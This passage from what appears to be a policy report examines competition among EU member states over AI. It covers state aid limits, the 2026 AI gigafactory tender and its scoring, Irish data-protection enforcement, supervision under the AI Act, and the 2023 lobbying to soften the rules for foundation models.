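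For large strategic projects, the Commission usually limits aid to the funding gap. This is the amount by which a project's expected costs, including a normal return to investors, exceed its expected revenue, all in today's money. Suppose a computing site would cost €5 billion and bring in €4.6 billion. The government may then pay up to €400 million, but not €600 million to outbid another country's offer of €500 million. The limit depends on the company's own forecasts, so a company can get more aid by making its project look less profitable than it is.

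The Commission has also widened the exceptions. Several governments can jointly fund an "important project of common European interest" if it brings benefits beyond the companies and countries involved. In December 2023 the Commission approved one for cloud computing, with up to €1.2 billion from seven member states. It has allowed large subsidies for chip factories of a kind Europe does not yet have, such as €5 billion from Germany in 2024 for a plant in Dresden.

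These exceptions most benefit the governments that can afford to use them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Commission temporarily relaxed its rules, and by January 2023 it had approved about €672 billion in aid. Germany accounted for 53% of that and France for 24%, although the two countries produce only about two-fifths of the EU's output. Governments paid out much less than the Commission had approved, and little of the money was related to AI. But the figures show how unequal a subsidy contest between member states could become if the Commission stopped restricting it.

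### Seventy-seven proposals for seven places

The EU's largest AI project, the construction of AI gigafactories, replaces separate national subsidies with one competition. Gigafactories are very large computing sites that companies will build and run, with the EU and national governments as guaranteed customers. The European Commission received 77 informal proposals in 2025, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, though Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* lists 76 proposals. The Commission then planned only four or five sites, so most proposals had to merge or drop out.

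The formal competition for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers, runs it. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have joined and that EU and national funding could reach €10 billion.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
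|---|---|---|
| Places | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Participating states | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Minimum chips at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Eight more states contribute to the medium sites without being listed as participants. If the participants are the likely hosts, ten countries are now competing for seven places.

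The chip numbers are in units of Nvidia's H100, an older chip. Under the conversion table in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), one chip in Nvidia's newest listed system counts as 7.26 H100s, so about 13,800 of the newer chips would meet the final minimum for a large site.

Most of the public money is still uncertain. The EU's share could reach €5 billion, but only €1 billion comes from its current budget, and the rest depends on the budget for 2028–2034. The EU and the host states will pay for computing time over five years, and the EU's payments are capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A large site would therefore need equipment worth at least €5.9 billion to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. The companies pay for the buildings and running costs.

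### The national promise attached to each site

Host states must at least match the EU's payments. According to guidance that EuroHPC JU published before the competition opened, a government's promise to do so is binding if a consortium (a group of companies and other partners) wins with a site anywhere in its territory. Otherwise the promise lapses, though the government may still buy computing time from a winner elsewhere.

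A government can't easily use this promise to outbid its rivals. If national commitments for a site exceed the EU's share, the governments reduce them to match it. Governments must also follow state aid rules when they buy extra computing time or give a consortium land or equipment.

National governments also have no vote on which consortium wins. The guidance links this to state aid law, which applies when a government is responsible for the decision to support a company. If governments could choose the winner, the payments would look more like ordinary national subsidies.

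Governments are involved in some of the bids. Spain's consortium includes the national government and the government of Catalonia, as well as Telefónica and Banco Santander, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that a state development bank is steering Portugal's bid. The tender lets public bodies join a consortium, but the earlier guidance had told governments to avoid giving any bidder preferential treatment or inside information.

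The matching rule favours richer countries. Over both phases, a large site could require €1 billion from its host, which is about 0.4% of Greece's annual output but about 0.02% of Germany's. Several countries can share the cost, and the Commission encourages governments to use EU regional funds. In October, Spain had secured €50 million for the expansion phase, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Claiming the full EU contribution would take €800 million.

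The competition for AI gigafactories has moved slowly. No bids had arrived by late October, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. El Derecho reports that bidders for large sites now have until 30 December to prepare their proposals.

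The sites may open as late as 18 months after the winners sign their contracts in 2027, so some may not operate until late 2028 or 2029. The programme will do little to speed up frontier AI before then.

### What earns points

The tender scores bids in several stages. Multiplying the weights together gives each item's share of the final score.

| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Low price for public users | 25% |
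| Sound finances | 20% |
| Number of chips | 12.5% |
| Range and quality of AI services | 12.5% |
| European sovereignty and added value | 6% |
| Benefits for European AI companies, research and skills | 4% |
| User support, cybersecurity and trustworthiness | 3% |
| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 2% |
| Power supply | 1.6% |
| Other technical quality | 13.4% |

Sovereignty counts for more than its 6% weighting because judges also consider European control under other headings, and some ownership and location conditions are compulsory.

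No criterion rewards an operator for checking whether the models that customers train are dangerous. When scoring services, the judges consider safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act alongside ready-made models and other products. "Trustworthiness" mainly concerns protecting data and keeping foreign governments out. Operators must screen everyone who wants to use the site, but the stated purpose is to protect Europe's security and strategic interests, not to check how customers test their models.

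The tender requires sites to comply with the AI Act, which puts safety duties on developers. That is a reasonable argument for leaving model safety out of the score. But a consortium that offered stronger checks than the law requires would gain almost nothing. By contrast, a bidder for a large site that promises 200,000 chips after expansion instead of 100,000 adds five points out of 100 to its final score, enough to make up for a price 25% above the cheapest bid.

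These sites could train models that the EU considers risky. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, the 40,000 chips required for the first phase of a large site would pass the EU threshold in about a week and reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the three American state laws, in about ten weeks.

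### Whether central selection reduces duplication

The EU's competition for gigafactory funding should prevent some duplication, because at most seven of the projects that applied will receive money. In China, a city can build a computing centre because its neighbour has one. Governments that back losing EU bids keep their money, and each bidder has to show that private investors and customers want its site.

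The EU has still chosen to spread its support. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites are expected to be in at least seven member states. At the minimum required computing load, seven sites would total 930 megawatts, roughly the scale of the single cluster that Meta is building in Ohio. One site of that size would be better for training a very large model than seven sites in different countries. But it would be much harder to persuade 18 governments to support a site that only one of them could host.

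Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects the sites to help start-ups build "the most advanced AI models", according to The Sofia Globe's *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026). But the operators may rent much of their capacity to large cloud companies, including American ones. They need only make their best efforts to reserve a single block of chips when public customers want to train a very large model. The programme may therefore do more for AI adoption than for frontier models.

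Some of the rivalry has moved from subsidies to publicity and influence. France announced its €100 million commitment as soon as the competition opened. Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026) reports that Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said a month later that he was "absolutely convinced" Spain would win one of the first places. Spain and Portugal discussed a joint bid but had not agreed on one by October, even though the tender favours projects that serve several countries.

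Governments also have good reason to lobby over the rules. In late 2025, von der Leyen hinted that countries with existing EU-backed AI computing centres might get priority, which would have helped Finland. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* reported in November 2026 that the Commission was demanding more powerful chips, and that this made it harder for Spain to compete with Germany, Italy and Greece. There is no evidence that a rival government asked for the change.

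It is also unclear how much governments and companies have spent preparing bids. The public payments start only when a site is ready, so governments will not pay for one that never opens. Consortia may still spend heavily on land and grid connections before they know whether they have won.

Regions within member states also compete. Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Federalism* that all 16 German states had written AI or digital strategies. Bavaria compared itself with competing states and wanted Munich to become a "world-class AI centre", while North Rhine-Westphalia also claimed a leading role. The first state strategies devoted to AI appeared only after the national strategy of 2018, and several copied its language. German regional leaders answer to voters rather than to superiors who can promote them, so promotion contests cannot be the only reason regions follow a national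 AI plan.

### Ireland and data protection

A government can also attract companies by supervising them gently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets the same privacy rules in every member state. But a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy regulator of the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland.

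This arrangement gives Ireland a reason to be lenient. If strict enforcement drove a company away, Ireland would lose jobs and tax revenue. But Ireland has only about 1% of the EU's population, so most of the people whom strict enforcement protects live in other member states.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said in 2021 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had left 98% of major EU cases unresolved. In 2023 it said that other countries' authorities had overruled the DPC in 75% of its decisions in EU cases. The DPC disputed such criticism, arguing that large cases take time because companies have a right to a fair procedure and often go to court, and that it had imposed two-thirds of all data protection fines in Europe in 2022.

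Some of those fines were large because other authorities insisted. The DPC first proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after a board of all the national authorities intervened. In 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although it had originally argued against any fine.

These cases show that the DPC was more cautious than its counterparts, but not that it wanted to keep companies in Ireland. Fear of losing in court could also explain this caution, and many of the companies had come for Ireland's low taxes long before 2018. The DPC has also acted against AI developers. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

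AI companies can still change their main supervisor by opening an office. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, when OpenAI had no European headquarters. OpenAI then set one up in Dublin, and in December 2024 the Italian authority passed its file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

### Who supervises AI under the AI Act

The AI Act avoids this problem for the most capable models. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, so a developer has the same supervisor whether its office is in Dublin, Paris or San Francisco. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

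Central supervision also has a conflict of interest, because the Commission promotes gigafactories so that Europe can build frontier models and also supervises those models. If Europe had only one or two frontier developers, officials might hesitate to delay them, as a Chinese city might with a company in which it owns shares. The Commission has less reason to be lenient with American developers, which make most of the leading models.

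National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and they do not have to defer to the country where the company is based. If an authority finds that a system is dangerous, it can restrict the system in its own market. If another country objects, the Commission settles the dispute. An employer in Spain therefore cannot escape Spanish supervision by buying software from Ireland.

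Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an outside body, and companies can choose which approved body to use because its certificate is valid throughout the EU. A country could attract certification business by approving lenient bodies, although the Commission can investigate those it considers unfit. Companies assess many other high-risk systems themselves, so national inspectors are the main outside check on those systems.

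### Late authorities and sandboxes

Many member states, including Germany and France, missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their supervisory authorities. Delay is weak evidence that a government wanted to help its companies, because it can have other causes, such as the early election Germany held in February 2025. Whatever the cause, companies face weak supervision in a country without a working authority.

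Understaffing has a similar effect. The Act requires governments to give their authorities enough money and qualified staff, but lets each government decide how much is enough. An authority needs people who understand machine learning, and AI companies can usually pay them far more. If companies in a country use 2,000 high-risk systems, ten inspectors who can each examine four a year would take 50 years to inspect them all.

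Spain created a separate AI supervision agency in 2023, earlier than most member states, and several Spanish cities competed to host it. As in Shanghai, a local government can want a safety institution for the jobs and prestige it brings.

Regulatory sandboxes are a more open way to attract companies. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's guidance before selling it. The original Act required every member state to have at least one by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act for mistakes made in the sandbox, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

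Countries could compete by offering better advice and faster access to their sandboxes, which would help companies meet the rules. They could also compete by approving weak test plans. The Act discourages this by letting authorities suspend dangerous tests and requiring them to publish yearly reports on their sandboxes. Running a sandbox also takes staff, so a small authority that wants to attract start-ups may have fewer people to inspect products already on sale.

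### Softening the law itself

Member states can also try to weaken a common rule before it takes effect. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers use to build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France hoped its start-up Mistral would compete with American developers, and Germany had similar but smaller hopes for Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

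France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to form a blocking minority. Four or more member states can block most EU laws if they have more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47%.

The three governments won only part of what they wanted. The final Act has binding rules and fines, but its strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Developers of freely available models without systemic risk are exempt from several duties. This suited Mistral, which had made some of its models freely available. Other governments and the European Parliament also shaped the compromise, so the three governments were only partly responsible for it.

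The rule applied equally to France and Germany, so neither could use it to gain an advantage over the other, and this was not a race to the bottom in the usual sense. The three governments wanted to help European developers catch up with American ones, but the exemptions also benefit American and Chinese developers. A common law stops a small country from undercutting the others on its own, but it also lets a few large countries weaken the rules for all 27 member states.
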